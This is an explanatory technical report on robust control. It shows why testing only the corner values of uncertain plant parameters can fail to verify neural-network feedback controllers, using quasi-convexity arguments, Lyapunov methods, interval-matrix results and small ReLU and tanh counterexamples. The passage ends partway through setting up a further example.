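# Why checking the vertices of a parameter polytope does not verify a neural feedback loop

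## What is a vertex check, and what has to be convex for it to work?

A neural feedback loop is a control system in which a neural network computes the control input from the state or measurements of the machine it steers. Engineers rarely know all of the machine's physical parameters exactly. The mass of a payload, the friction in a bearing and the gain of a motor may each be known only to lie within an interval, and the loop has to behave well for every combination. A common shortcut, called a vertex check, is to test only the corners of the parameter range, where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum. In some settings, passing this check proves that the loop behaves well for every combination, usually because some function of the parameters is convex. Three different procedures share this name, so it matters which function is convex.

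### The loop and its unknown parameter

The machine under control is the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, which together with the inputs still to come fixes its future. The controller π reads the state and returns the input u = π(x), and plant and controller together form the closed loop. With k counting time steps, the loop runs according to

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), θ),

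where f is the physics of the plant and the parameter θ collects the unknown numbers. θ stays constant during a run: the payload does not change halfway, but nobody knows it beforehand. Scherer and Weiland, in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in Control*, treat a fixed but unknown parameter as a family of time-invariant systems, one for each value, and a parameter that changes over time as a single time-varying system. The family is the case that matters here.

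This report takes the name "neural feedback loop" from Everett's *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), which uses it for closed-loop systems with neural-network components. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses "neural feedback system" and lists "neural network control systems" as another name. The network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, and every layer but the last then applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. Two common choices are ReLU, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

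A cart on a straight track has a mass m between 1 and 2 and a friction coefficient b between 0.1 and 0.3. Under a control force u, its speed s changes to s + h(u − bs)/m over a time step of length h. The possible pairs (m, b) fill a rectangle, which is a simple parameter polytope. A parameter polytope is the convex hull of finitely many parameter values, and engineers assume it contains the true value. Setting (m, b) to one of the four corners gives a vertex plant.

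The new speed is not affine in m, meaning it is not a constant plus a linear function of m. But with θ₁ = 1/m and θ₂ = b/m it becomes s + hθ₁u − hθ₂s, which is affine in the pair (θ₁, θ₂). The same carts now correspond exactly to the points of a trapezoid with corners (1, 0.1), (1, 0.3), (0.5, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.15). A change of coordinates is not always exact. Scherer and Weiland work with a matrix that has (δ₃ − 10)/(δ₁ + 1) as an entry, and they replace the ratio with a new parameter that has its own interval. The resulting box contains the original family, but also combinations that the family cannot produce.

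Two common requirements are stability and safety over a horizon. A loop is stable if, when started near its resting state, it stays near that state and eventually returns to it. It is safe over a horizon of N steps if it avoids a set of forbidden states for all N steps from every allowed initial state. To prove safety, verification tools use the reachable set, the set of all states the loop can be in at a given time. Computing this set exactly is usually infeasible, so the tools compute an enclosure, a larger set guaranteed to contain it. If the enclosure contains no forbidden states at any step, the loop is safe. If it contains some, the loop may still be safe, because those states may not be reachable.

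It helps to reduce the requirement to a single number g(θ) that measures how badly the loop violates it when the parameter is θ. Suppose a wall stands at position 10 on the cart's track, and let c(x) be the position minus 10. Then

g(θ) = the largest value of c(x(k)) over all allowed x(0) and all k = 0, …, N,

and the loop is safe for θ exactly when g(θ) ≤ 0. Linear loops have a similar number for stability, which engineers compute from eigenvalues. The engineer wants g(θ) ≤ 0 on the whole polytope and has computed g at its vertices.

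### Why a quasi-convex function peaks at a vertex

A function g is quasi-convex if, on the segment between any two points, it never rises above the larger of its two end values:

g(λθ + (1 − λ)θ′) ≤ max{g(θ), g(θ′)} for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

Equivalently, every sublevel set {θ : g(θ) ≤ α} is convex. Border (2019) sets this equivalence as an exercise in *Quasiconvex Functions I*. Every convex function has convex sublevel sets, and so does every function of one variable that is monotone or that falls and then rises.

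To prove the maximum principle, let P be a polytope with vertices v₁, …, v_M, let g be quasi-convex on P, and let α be the largest of the values g(v₁), …, g(v_M). The set S = {θ in P : g(θ) ≤ α} contains every vertex by the choice of α, and it is convex because g is quasi-convex. Since P is the smallest convex set that contains the vertices, S is all of P. Therefore, g never exceeds its largest vertex value on P.

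*Robustness of DC Power Networks under Weight Control* (2016) proves the corresponding result for minima of quasi-concave functions by removing one vertex at a time. To adapt the proof to maxima of a quasi-convex function g, we write a point of P as a convex combination of v₁ and some point w in the convex hull of the other vertices. By quasi-convexity, g at that point is at most max{g(v₁), g(w)}. We then repeat this step on w, using quasi-convexity once each time, until only vertices remain.

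Both proofs need a set with finitely many corners, but neither needs g to be continuous. *Sparse Recovery over Graph Incidence Matrices* (2018) states the principle for continuous g on any compact convex set, with the maximum at an extreme point, meaning a point that is not a mixture of two others in the set. The extreme points of a disc are its whole boundary circle, so the principle still holds for a disc of parameters but does not give a finite test.

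Quasi-convexity is the better condition to work with than convexity, because some ordinary physical quantities have the one and not the other. The cart's acceleration (u − bs)/m, as a function of m and b, is a ratio of two affine functions. *Weighted slice rank and a minimax correspondence to Strassen's spectra* (2020) notes that ratios of linear functions are generally neither convex nor concave, and derives from the quasi-convex version of the principle that they still attain both their maximum and their minimum over a polytope at vertices. (The denominator must keep its sign, as a mass does.)

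Fewer operations preserve quasi-convexity than convexity. The maximum of any number of quasi-convex functions is quasi-convex, since its sublevel sets are intersections of convex sets. For safety, this means that the g defined above is quasi-convex in θ if c(x(k)) is quasi-convex in θ for each fixed starting state and time. But a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. On the interval from 0 to 1, √θ rises and √(1 − θ) falls, so both are quasi-convex, yet their sum is 1 at each end and about 1.41 in the middle. The same problem can arise with a requirement on a total, such as the fuel used over a run, because the total is a sum.

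### Sufficient, but not necessary

The function g(θ) = θ(1 − θ) − 0.1 on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how a vertex check can miss a violation. At both vertices g equals −0.1, which is safe, but it rises to 0.15 in the middle. The requirement fails for every θ between about 0.11 and 0.89, more than three quarters of the interval. The vertex values alone cannot distinguish g from a constant function equal to −0.1, which is safe everywhere.

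g can reach its maximum at a vertex even if it is not quasi-convex. Alikoc and Hengster-Movric (2019), in *Robust cooperative synchronization of homogeneous agents with delays on directed communication graphs*, quote a theorem of Apkarian and Tuan from 2000 that says it is enough for g to be quasi-convex along the directions of the polytope's edges. The edges of a box run parallel to the axes, so there g only has to be quasi-convex in each parameter separately, with the others held fixed. From any point of the box, we can move the first parameter to whichever end of its range gives the larger g, then do the same with each of the others in turn. Because g is quasi-convex in each parameter, no move lowers it, and the last move ends at a vertex.

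On the square where θ₁ and θ₂ both run from −1 to 1, the product θ₁θ₂ equals −1 at the vertices (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and 0 halfway between them, so it is not quasi-convex. But it is affine in each parameter separately, so its maximum, 1, is at a vertex.

A vertex check can also give the right answer when g does not meet such conditions. For example, g may have a bump in the interior that stays lower than its value at one of the vertices, or that stays below zero and so violates nothing. But the engineer cannot know that the answer is right without information about g between the vertices, which the check was meant to make unnecessary. A violation at a vertex, however, refutes the claim about the whole family whatever the shape of g, because the vertex belongs to the polytope.

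### Three procedures under one name

In a separate vertex check, the engineer sets θ to each vertex in turn and simulates or formally verifies the resulting loop on its own, which gives one verdict for each of M plants. Simulation is incomplete even for a single plant because, as Everett points out, sampled trajectories can miss reachable states. Formal verification accounts for those states at each vertex, but it doesn't cover the parameter values between vertices. To extend the results to the whole polytope, the engineer needs g to reach its maximum at a vertex. Here g is the outcome of a complete run, in which θ acts at every step and the controller reacts to the result. Even for linear systems, Scherer and Weiland warn that testing the eigenvalue condition at the vertices alone "will generally not suffice".

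The second procedure tests a shared certificate. The engineer looks for one Lyapunov function V, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory and so proves stability, and tests the decrease at every vertex:

V(f(x, π(x), vᵢ)) − V(x) < 0 for every state x other than the resting state, and for every i.

(For safety, a single invariant set, meaning a set of states that no trajectory starting inside it leaves, can replace V.) Now V(f(x, π(x), θ)) − V(x) has to be convex in θ for each fixed x. With x fixed, π(x) is a constant, however complicated the network is. If f is affine in θ and V is convex, the expression is convex in θ, and the maximum principle applies at each state.

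This works because V is the same at every vertex. An engineer who finds a different Lyapunov function for each vertex plant has proved only that each of those plants is stable. That is still a separate check of each vertex, though with better evidence. A stable family may not have a common V of the form the engineer searches for, so a failed search leaves stability undecided. Scherer and Weiland call this conservatism the main disadvantage of searching for one quadratic V.

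The third procedure uses the vertices of the parameter polytope to bound a single time step of the plant. If f is affine in θ, then for a fixed state x and input u, the possible next states f(x, u, θ) form a convex set, which is the convex hull of the M points f(x, u, v₁), …, f(x, u, v_M). The farthest the next state can get in any given direction is therefore the maximum over these M points.

In practice, the computation starts from a set of states, so it must also bound the network's output across that set. The crude way is to find the extreme control inputs and apply both at every state. Everett objects that this is too conservative, since the controller is unlikely to output both extremes at the same state, and instead uses linear bounds that tie the input to the state. He compares methods on a small linear plant with two states, measuring error as the excess area of the enclosure relative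 to a tight box around sampled states. Two methods that treat the network and plant separately had errors of 654,556 and 70,218, while two that treat them together, without splitting the set of initial states, had errors of 1,590 and 207.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to cover a horizon of T steps: apply the one-step bound T times, each time starting from the last enclosure, or apply it once to a computation that contains T copies of f. When θ is unknown, the first option still gives a valid bound, because each enclosure contains the states reached under interior parameters as well as those reached at the vertices. But θ can take any value in the polytope at each step, so the enclosure also covers runs in which θ jumps from one vertex to another, which the real plant cannot do. The second option can keep θ the same throughout.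 However, θ then acts more than once, so the final state is in general no longer affine in θ, and evaluating the T-step computation only at the vertices is not enough.

### How many vertices there are

A box in p parameters has 2^p vertices, one for each way of picking the lower or upper end of every interval. For small p, checking them all takes very little computation. The cart needs four runs, while a grid with ten values per parameter needs a hundred and still leaves gaps between its points. With ten parameters the box has 1,024 vertices, and with twenty it has 1,048,576.

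Each vertex may also require a long computation. On the same two-state plant, with a ReLU network of two hidden layers of five neurons, Everett reports about 0.017 seconds for the faster of the two joint methods and about 43 seconds for the tighter one. If every vertex plant took the same time, the faster method would need 17 seconds for ten unknown parameters and five hours for twenty. The tighter method would need twelve hours for ten and about seventeen months for twenty.

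A simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, has fewer vertices than a box, only p + 1, but engineers usually get their uncertainty as one interval per parameter, and a simplex large enough to contain the resulting box includes many plants that cannot occur. In some problems, theory reduces the number of systems to check. If every entry of an n × n system matrix has its own interval, the box has n² parameters and 2^(n²) vertices. For a shared quadratic Lyapunov function, *A new vertex result for robustness problems* (2007) shows that checking 2^(2n) specially constructed systems is enough. For n = 5, that is 1,024 instead of 33,554,432. The number still grows exponentially, which the paper describes as unsurprising because the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

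## Why does the vertex check work in linear robust control, and where does it already fail?

When both the plant and the controller are linear, a few lines of algebra justify testing a shared certificate at the vertices. Let the controller be u = Kx with a fixed matrix K. In continuous time the closed loop is then

dx/dt = A(θ)x,

and A(θ) is affine in θ whenever the plant's own matrices are. Let A₁, …, A_M be its values at the vertices of the polytope. A single known matrix A gives a stable loop exactly when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, since those real parts are the rates at which the components of the motion grow or decay. In discrete time, all eigenvalues must have absolute value below 1.

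### One quadratic function for the whole family

The usual candidate for a Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, meaning that V(x) > 0 for every x other than zero. Along a trajectory,

dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x,

so V decreases if AᵀP + PA is negative definite, written AᵀP + PA ≺ 0. Lyapunov showed around 1890 that a single matrix A has such a P exactly when it is stable. For a polytope, the engineer looks for one P that satisfies

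AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≺ 0 for i = 1, …, M.

Any θ in the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, with non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Because A is affine in θ, A(θ) is the same weighted average of the Aᵢ. With P fixed, AᵀP + PA is linear in A, and therefore

A(θ)ᵀP + PA(θ) = Σ λᵢ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ).

A weighted average of negative definite matrices is negative definite, so V decreases for every plant in the family. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) calls a family with such a P quadratically stable.

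The cart with mass between 1 and 2 is a small example. Let p be its position relative to a target and s its speed, and let the controller be u = −p − 2s. In the coordinates θ₁ = 1/m and θ₂ = b/m, the loop is dp/dt = s and ds/dt = θ₁u − θ₂s. For V = p² + ps + s²,

dV/dt = −θ₁p² + (2 − 4θ₁ − θ₂)ps + (1 − 4θ₁ − 2θ₂)s².

At the corner (1, 0.1) the expression is −p² − 2.1ps − 3.2s², and at (0.5, 0.05) it is −0.5p² − 0.05ps − 1.1s². Each is negative unless p and s are both zero, and the same holds at the other two corners. Since every coefficient is affine in θ, this V proves that all the carts are stable.

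Boyd and colleagues credit Horisberger and Belanger's 1976 paper, *Regulators for linear, time invariant plants with uncertain parameters*, with the remark that finding a shared quadratic function for several linear systems is a convex problem. In 1982, Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii were perhaps the first to use an algorithm guaranteed to solve such a problem. From the late 1980s, interior-point methods made the computation fast. Boyd and colleagues think the topic probably came late because simultaneous inequalities for several matrices do not reduce to the Riccati equations and frequency plots that control engineers had relied on.

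In discrete time, x(k+1) = A(θ)x(k), and V decreases if AᵀPA − P ≺ 0. Here A appears twice in a product, so the expression is not affine in A. The Schur complement removes the product. It is the rule that a block matrix [[X, Yᵀ], [Y, Z]], written row by row and with Z positive definite, is positive definite exactly when X − YᵀZ⁻¹Y is. With X = Z = P and Y = PA, the condition becomes

[[P, AᵀP], [PA, P]] ≻ 0,

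which is affine in A. If it holds at the vertices for one P, averaging again extends it to the whole polytope.

The same device helps when the engineer wants to find K and V together. In continuous time, *A new vertex result for robustness problems with interval matrix uncertainty* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2008) uses W = P⁻¹ and Y = KW as unknowns, which makes the inequality affine both in the unknowns and in the uncertain plant matrices A and B. With five states, two inputs and an interval for every entry of A and B, there are 2³⁵ vertices, more than 10¹⁰. The paper's theorem reduces the number to 4,096.

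The reduction is easiest to see when there is no controller to design. For a fixed state x, the quantity xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x is twice the sum of the terms (Px)ᵢaᵢⱼxⱼ. The worst aᵢⱼ is at its upper limit if (Px)ᵢ and xⱼ have the same sign, and at its lower limit if their signs differ. So the signs of the n entries of x and the n entries of Px determine the worst matrix, and there are at most 2²ⁿ combinations.

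### Separately stable vertices

None of this works if the engineer only checks that each vertex matrix is stable. Take

A₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]].

The matrices A₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]] are both stable, with −1 as a double eigenvalue. Their midpoint, [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], has eigenvalues 4 and −6, so it is unstable. In A₁ and A₂ only one state drives the other, so a disturbance cannot feed back to the state where it started. At the midpoint each state drives the other with gain 5, which is enough to overcome the decay. At a fraction λ of the way from A₁ to A₂ the eigenvalues are −1 ± 10√(λ(1 − λ)), so only about the first and last one per cent of the segment is stable.

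Each of the two matrices has its own quadratic Lyapunov function, by Lyapunov's theorem. They cannot share one, because a shared function would prove that their midpoint is stable, and it is not.

In *On the stability of interval matrices*, Franzè, Carotenuto and Muraca recount that Bialas (1983, for continuous time) and Jiang (1988, for discrete time) wrongly claimed that an interval matrix, in which each entry has its own interval, is stable if and only if all its vertex matrices are. They trace the lack of a simple vertex test to the characteristic polynomial det(sI − A), whose roots are the eigenvalues of A. Its coefficients contain products of different entries of A, so they are not affine in the parameters even when A is.

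### When a shared function asks for too much

The proof with a shared P uses A(θ) only at the current instant, so it also covers a parameter that jumps around during the run. That is more than a plant with a constant parameter needs, and some families are stable for every constant parameter but unstable under jumps. One is

A(λ) = [[−0.1, 1 + 9λ], [−(10 − 9λ), −0.1]] for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

Its eigenvalues have real part −0.1 for every fixed λ. But if λ switches between 0 and 1 each time the state crosses a coordinate axis, in the right order, the state grows about ninefold per unit of time. This family therefore has no shared Lyapunov function of any form, since such a function would have to decrease as the state grows.

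Even a family that tolerates every jump may lack a shared quadratic function. Boyd and colleagues give the example

A₁ = [[−100, 0], [0, −1]] and A₂ = [[8, −9], [120, −18]].

No positive definite P works for both A₁ and A₂, which can be shown with the matrices Q₁ = [[0.1, 3], [3, 90]] and Q₂ = [[2.7, 1], [1, 1]], neither of which has a negative eigenvalue. If such a P existed, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Q₁(A₁ᵀP + PA₁) + Q₂(A₂ᵀP + PA₂) would be negative. But this trace equals the trace of P times A₁Q₁ + Q₁A₁ᵀ + A₂Q₂ + Q₂A₂ᵀ, which is [[5.2, 2], [2, 24]]. Since this matrix and P are both positive definite, the trace is positive.

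The larger of two quadratic functions, max{14x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂², x₂²}, does prove this family stable. It is convex, so the averaging argument still applies. According to Boyd and colleagues, every family that is stable under arbitrary jumps has some convex Lyapunov function, but finding one generally takes a lot of computation and may be intractable.

For a constant parameter, V can instead differ from plant to plant. In *Affine parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions and real parametric uncertainty*, Gahinet, Apkarian and Chilali (1996) replace the fixed P with P(θ) = P₀ + θ₁P₁ + … + θ_pP_p. For the family A(λ) above, V = (10 − 9λ)x₁² + (1 + 9λ)x₂² has this form and satisfies dV/dt = −0.2V for every λ. This proves stability for every constant λ but does not cover jumps in λ.

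However, A(θ)ᵀP(θ) + P(θ)A(θ) contains products of parameters, so checking that it is negative definite at the vertices is no longer enough. For example, the matrices [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and [[−1, 0], [10, −1]] are both stable, so each has a valid P. Interpolating between these gives a P(θ) that passes the check at both vertices, even though the midpoint of the two matrices is unstable.

So the test needs a further condition on the products. If the parameters fill a box and A(θ) = E₀ + θ₁E₁ + … + θ_pE_p, it is enough that no EᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢEᵢ has a negative eigenvalue. These matrices are the coefficients of θᵢ², so the condition makes dV/dt convex in each parameter separately for any fixed state, and its maximum over the box is at a vertex. The extra condition can reject stable families, and Gahinet and colleagues acknowledge "some conservatism" in their construction.

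In discrete time, De Oliveira and colleagues (1999), in *A new discrete-time robust stability conditions*, avoid the products by introducing an auxiliary matrix G. They look for a separate positive definite Pᵢ at each vertex and one G for all of them, such that

[[Pᵢ, AᵢᵀGᵀ], [GAᵢ, G + Gᵀ − Pᵢ]] ≻ 0 for every i.

Here Aᵢ multiplies only G, so the inequality is affine in Aᵢ and Pᵢ together, and averaging the vertex inequalities with weights λᵢ extends it to every θ, with P(θ) = Σ λᵢPᵢ. Replacing the bottom-right block with GP(θ)⁻¹Gᵀ, which is at least as large, preserves the inequality, and the Schur complement then gives P(θ) − A(θ)ᵀP(θ)A(θ) ≻ 0. Setting G and every Pᵢ equal to one P recovers the earlier test, so the new condition accepts every family that the old one accepts. The vertices must still share G, but each can have its own Lyapunov matrix Pᵢ.

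More flexible functions can remove the remaining conservatism. *An Exact Stability Analysis Test for Single-Parameter* cites a result by Chesi and colleagues that quadratic functions whose P(θ) is a homogeneous polynomial in the parameters characterise the stability of a polytope of matrices. The paper itself derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the stability of systems that depend polynomially on one parameter. Raising the degree of P(θ) generally adds unknowns and makes the inequalities larger.

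### What holds for polynomials but not for matrices

Some exact tests need no Lyapunov function, provided the uncertainty enters the characteristic polynomial in a simple way. Kharitonov's theorem of 1978 covers continuous-time polynomials a₀ + a₁s + … + aₙsⁿ in which each coefficient varies independently within its own interval and the leading coefficient cannot be zero. All of these polynomials are stable if and only if four particular vertex polynomials are. The coefficients of those four, from a₀ upwards, repeat the patterns LLUU, UULL, ULLU and LUUL, where L is a lower limit and U an upper one. For polynomials of degree 10, the test therefore checks four of the 2,048 vertices.

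The proof follows the polynomial's value along the imaginary axis, because a root has to cross that axis before the polynomial becomes unstable. At s = jω, the real part is a₀ − a₂ω² + a₄ω⁴ − … and the imaginary part is ω(a₁ − a₃ω² + …). The two parts share no coefficients, so at each frequency ω the possible values fill a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, whose corners are the values of the four special polynomials. If a polynomial in the family had a root at jω, the rectangle at that frequency would contain zero.

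Suppose the four polynomials are stable and, as ω increases, zero first enters through a horizontal side of the rectangle. The two corners on that side then lie to the left and right of zero. The value of a stable polynomial always turns anticlockwise around zero as ω increases, so the right corner moves up and the left one moves down. This would tilt the side, which is impossible because it must stay horizontal. The same reasoning excludes the vertical sides. In discrete time, the stability boundary is the unit circle, where the even and odd coefficients do not separate in this way.

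Kharitonov's theorem requires independent coefficients, but one physical parameter usually affects several at once. The 1988 edge theorem of Bartlett, Hollot and Huang allows coefficients that are affine in shared parameters. If the degree stays constant, the whole polytope of polynomials is stable exactly when all its edges are. An edge has only one free parameter, so it is much easier to test than the full polytope. Checking only the vertices is not enough. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, s³ + as² + bs + c is stable when all three coefficients are positive and ab > c. The polynomials with (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0.5) and (9, 9, 79.5) are stable, but their midpoint, (5, 5, 40), is not, because 25 is less than 40.

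The edge check does not carry over to matrices, as Barmish, Fu and Saleh showed in 1988. They constructed a 4×4 matrix with two uncertain entries that is stable on all four edges of its parameter box. But it is unstable at the interior point (0.5, 1.0), where it has the eigenvalues 0.0026 ± 1.376j. The oscillation grows by only about 5 per cent over 20 units of time, so a short simulation at that point could miss the instability.

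The edge theorem does not apply directly to the box's polynomials because their coefficients contain the product of the two uncertain entries. Each edge of the box maps to a straight segment between two polynomials, but the interior maps to a curved surface. The convex hull of the four corner polynomials contains this surface, and the hull can have two more edges, the diagonals that join opposite corners. The edge theorem does apply to the hull. Since the hull contains an unstable polynomial and the four other edges are stable, at least one of the diagonals must contain an unstable polynomial.

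Checking the segments between all pairs of vertex polynomials is therefore a valid test. If all the segments are stable, so is the family, but an unstable polynomial on a segment may not be the characteristic polynomial of any matrix in the family. For a 3×3 interval matrix, Franzè and colleagues count 512 vertices and 130,816 segments, and checking the segments took them about 957 seconds. A 4×4 interval matrix has 65,536 vertices and more than two billion segments. Computing the eigenvalues at the vertices took 954 seconds, and they estimated that checking the segments would take 180 days.

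Their alternative bounds the eigenvalues of the whole family with discs in the complex plane. It took 0.05 seconds on the 3×3 example, but it can fail to confirm that a stable family is stable. Among 10,000 random 2×2 interval matrices, the exact test found 3,130 stable families, and the disc test confirmed only 1,737 of them.

### Families for which stable vertices are enough

For some classes of matrices, checking each vertex separately is enough. A 2×2 matrix is stable in continuous time exactly when its trace is negative and its determinant is positive. If every entry varies independently over its own interval, both quantities are affine in each entry separately, so their extreme values occur at vertices of the box, and the whole family is stable if the vertices are. This result does not cover the segment from [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] to [[−1, 0], [10, −1]], which is not a box because one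 entry falls as the other rises. The smallest box containing the segment also has the vertex [[−1, 10], [10, −1]], whose eigenvalues are 9 and −11, so that box fails the vertex check.

For any polytope of symmetric matrices, checking the vertices is enough. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is the maximum of xᵀAx over vectors x of length 1. Each xᵀAx is affine in A, so their maximum is convex in A and reaches its largest value over the polytope at a vertex. Alamo and colleagues cite a result that 2ⁿ⁻¹ extreme matrices are enough for a symmetric n × n interval matrix. For n = 4, that is eight matrices instead of all 1,024 vertices.

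Yedavalli and Devarakonda, in *Sufficiency of Vertex Matrix Check for Robust Stability of Interval Matrices*, list several other classes:

- Normal matrices, which commute with their transposes. If the vertices are normal and stable, then A + Aᵀ is negative definite at each of them, so they share the Lyapunov function V = xᵀx.
- Metzler matrices, whose off-diagonal entries are all non-negative. The eigenvalue with the largest real part is itself real, and it never falls when an entry increases. For a box, the vertex with all entries at their upper limits decides the matter alone.
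- Families in which all eigenvalues are real. On a box, an eigenvalue could only become positive by passing through zero, where the determinant vanishes. The determinant is affine in each entry, and it has the same non-zero sign at all stable vertices, so it cannot vanish inside.

The box is essential to the vertex check for Metzler matrices and for matrices with real eigenvalues, since the matrices on the unstable segment are all Metzler and have only real eigenvalues.

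Yedavalli and Devarakonda add a class of matrices borrowed from ecology. The diagonal entries are negative, and the two entries that link any pair of states have opposite signs, as when a predator gains from its prey and the prey loses. Yedavalli and Devarakonda argue that stable vertices suffice for certain families of these matrices. But their argument depends on an eigenvalue property for which they give only what they call a "conceptual" proof, so it is weaker support than the short proofs available for the other classes.

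Outside such classes, an efficient exact test for large interval matrices is unlikely to exist. Nemirovskii (1993), in *Several NP-hard problems arising in robust stability analysis*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether all members of an interval matrix are nonsingular, or whether all have norm at most 1. *NP-hardness of some linear control design problems* credits him with the same result for stability. It adds that when each entry is either fixed or ranges from −1 to 1, it is also NP-hard to decide whether the family contains even one stable matrix. Rohn's *Checking Properties of Interval Matrices* shows that checking stability remains NP-hard even when every entry has the same tolerance, in both continuous and discrete time.

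NP-hardness is separate from the failure of the vertex check. Nemirovskii's list of NP-hard problems also includes deciding whether every member of a symmetric interval matrix is positive semidefinite. Checking every vertex does settle this question, but there are exponentially many vertices. With two or three unknown parameters, exact methods such as branch and bound can still be practical.

### Stable loops with unsafe trajectories

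A family that passes every stability test above can still violate a safety limit at an interior parameter. If θ is constant, the state after k steps is x(k) = A(θ)ᵏx(0), and if A is affine in θ, each entry of x(k) is a polynomial in θ of degree up to k. Such a polynomial need not be quasi-convex, so its maximum over the polytope may lie in the interior.

One state and one parameter are enough to show this. Let

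x(k+1) = x(k) + b(1 − x(k)), x(0) = 0,

where b is between 0.5 and 1.5. At each step the controller corrects a fraction b of the remaining distance to the target 1. The error 1 − x is multiplied by 1 − b each time, and |1 − b| is at most 0.5, so V = (1 − x)² is a shared Lyapunov function that falls by at least three quarters per step. Stability is beyond doubt.

After two steps, x(2) = 1 − (1 − b)². This equals 0.75 at both vertices but reaches its maximum of 1 at the centre, b = 1, where the plant reaches its target in a single step. If the requirement is x(2) ≤ 0.9, both vertex plants satisfy it, but every plant with b between about 0.68 and 1.32 violates it, which is 63 per cent of the interval.

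Whether the vertices give the right range depends on the time step. After one step, x(1) = b is affine in b, so its extremes are at the vertices. After three steps, x(3) = 1 − (1 − b)³ never decreases as b increases, so its extremes, 0.875 and 1.125, are also at the vertices.

Bounding one step at a time would have detected the violation. The first step gives the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Applying both extreme values of b to both ends of that interval bounds x(2) between 0.75 and 1.25, which includes the value 1 reached at b = 1. However, the loop reaches the upper bound of 1.25 only if b is 0.5 in one step and 1.5 in the other.

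## How does a ReLU or tanh controller break the argument?

A neural controller does not affect the vertex argument within a single time step. As in the test of a shared certificate, π(x) is constant at a fixed state x, whatever the network, so the next state is affine in θ if the plant is. For the polytopic linear model in *Cyclic Reformulation-Based Identification and Polytopic Uncertainty Modeling for Multirate Systems* (2026), with vertex matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ, the next state is Σ λᵢ(Aᵢx + Bᵢπ(x)), a weighted average of the vertex plants' next states. The same holds for a network with internal memory if the state includes the memory's contents.

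The argument breaks when the loop runs for more than one step, or when its resting state depends on θ. The loops below are invented examples, small enough to check by hand.

### The second step

After one step from a known initial state, the state x(1) depends on θ, and the network now reads it. For a linear plant, the second step gives

x(2) = A(θ)x(1) + B(θ)π(x(1)).

Here θ breaks the argument in two ways. First, the matrices multiply a state that already depends on θ, which creates products of parameters, as in linear loops. Second, the network applies a nonlinear function to x(1) before B(θ) multiplies the result. Everett says a fundamental challenge of neural feedback loops is that the network's outputs affect its next inputs, so any looseness in the output bounds compounds over time.

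Consider a plant with an unknown gain b between 0.5 and 1.5 and a controller with a single ReLU neuron:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·π(x(k)), π(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 1), x(0) = 0.

The controller applies a constant force of 1 up to position 1. Beyond that the force falls steeply, and from position 1.25 it points backwards. The requirement is that x stays at or below 1.6 for two steps.

Since π(0) = 1, the first step gives x(1) = b, which is at most 1.5 and therefore safe. If b ≤ 1, the neuron is still off, so π(b) = 1 and x(2) = b + b = 2b. If b is larger, the neuron is on, so π(b) = 1 − 4(b − 1) = 5 − 4b and

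x(2) = b + b(5 − 4b) = 6b − 4b².

| b | x(1) | π(x(1)) | x(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.153 | 1.153 | 0.388 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

Both vertex plants are safe, with largest positions of 1 and 1.5, but x(2) rises to 2 at b = 1. On the left branch, 2b exceeds 1.6 when b > 0.8. On the right branch, 6b − 4b² exceeds 1.6 when b is below the larger root of 4b² − 6b + 1.6 = 0, which is (6 + √10.4)/8 ≈ 1.153. Every plant with b between 0.8 and about 1.153, or 35 per cent of the interval, therefore violates the requirement.

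The weak plant moves only to 0.5 in the first step, and a second full push takes it to 1. The strong plant overshoots to 1.5 and the controller pulls it back. The plant with b = 1 lands exactly where the force is about to fall, so it receives a second full push from the worst possible position. (This loop would be a poor controller over a longer run. Its resting state is x = 1.25, where each step multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 4b, so no plant in the family returns to it. The example concerns only the two-step requirement.)

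A smooth controller also breaks the argument. If we replace the ReLU controller with π(x) = tanh(5 − 4x), a single tanh neuron that is close to 1 at small x and crosses zero at x = 1.25, then x(1) is b·tanh(5), almost exactly b, and x(2) is close to b(1 + tanh(5 − 4b)). At b = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, x(2) is about 1.00, 1.76 and 0.36. The peak is lower and rounder than with ReLU, but plants with b between about 0.83 and 1.14 still exceed 1.6.

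Tanh has no general property that rules out such a peak, because it is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. As the parameter changes the state, a tanh neuron's input can cross zero, and a negative output weight swaps the convex and concave regions. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) attributes the non-convex shape of reachable sets to the network and the plant dynamics together. Its method approximates each ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neuron by a quadratic function and adds a bound on the error, because convex enclosures are often too loose to prove anything.

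### How much of this is the network's fault?

Because b multiplies the control input at both steps, a linear controller could also have produced an interior peak in that example. To isolate the network's contribution, let the gain be known and equal to 1, and let the unknown parameter be a constant push θ between −0.5 and 0.5:

x(k+1) = x(k) + π(x(k)) + θ, x(0) = 0.

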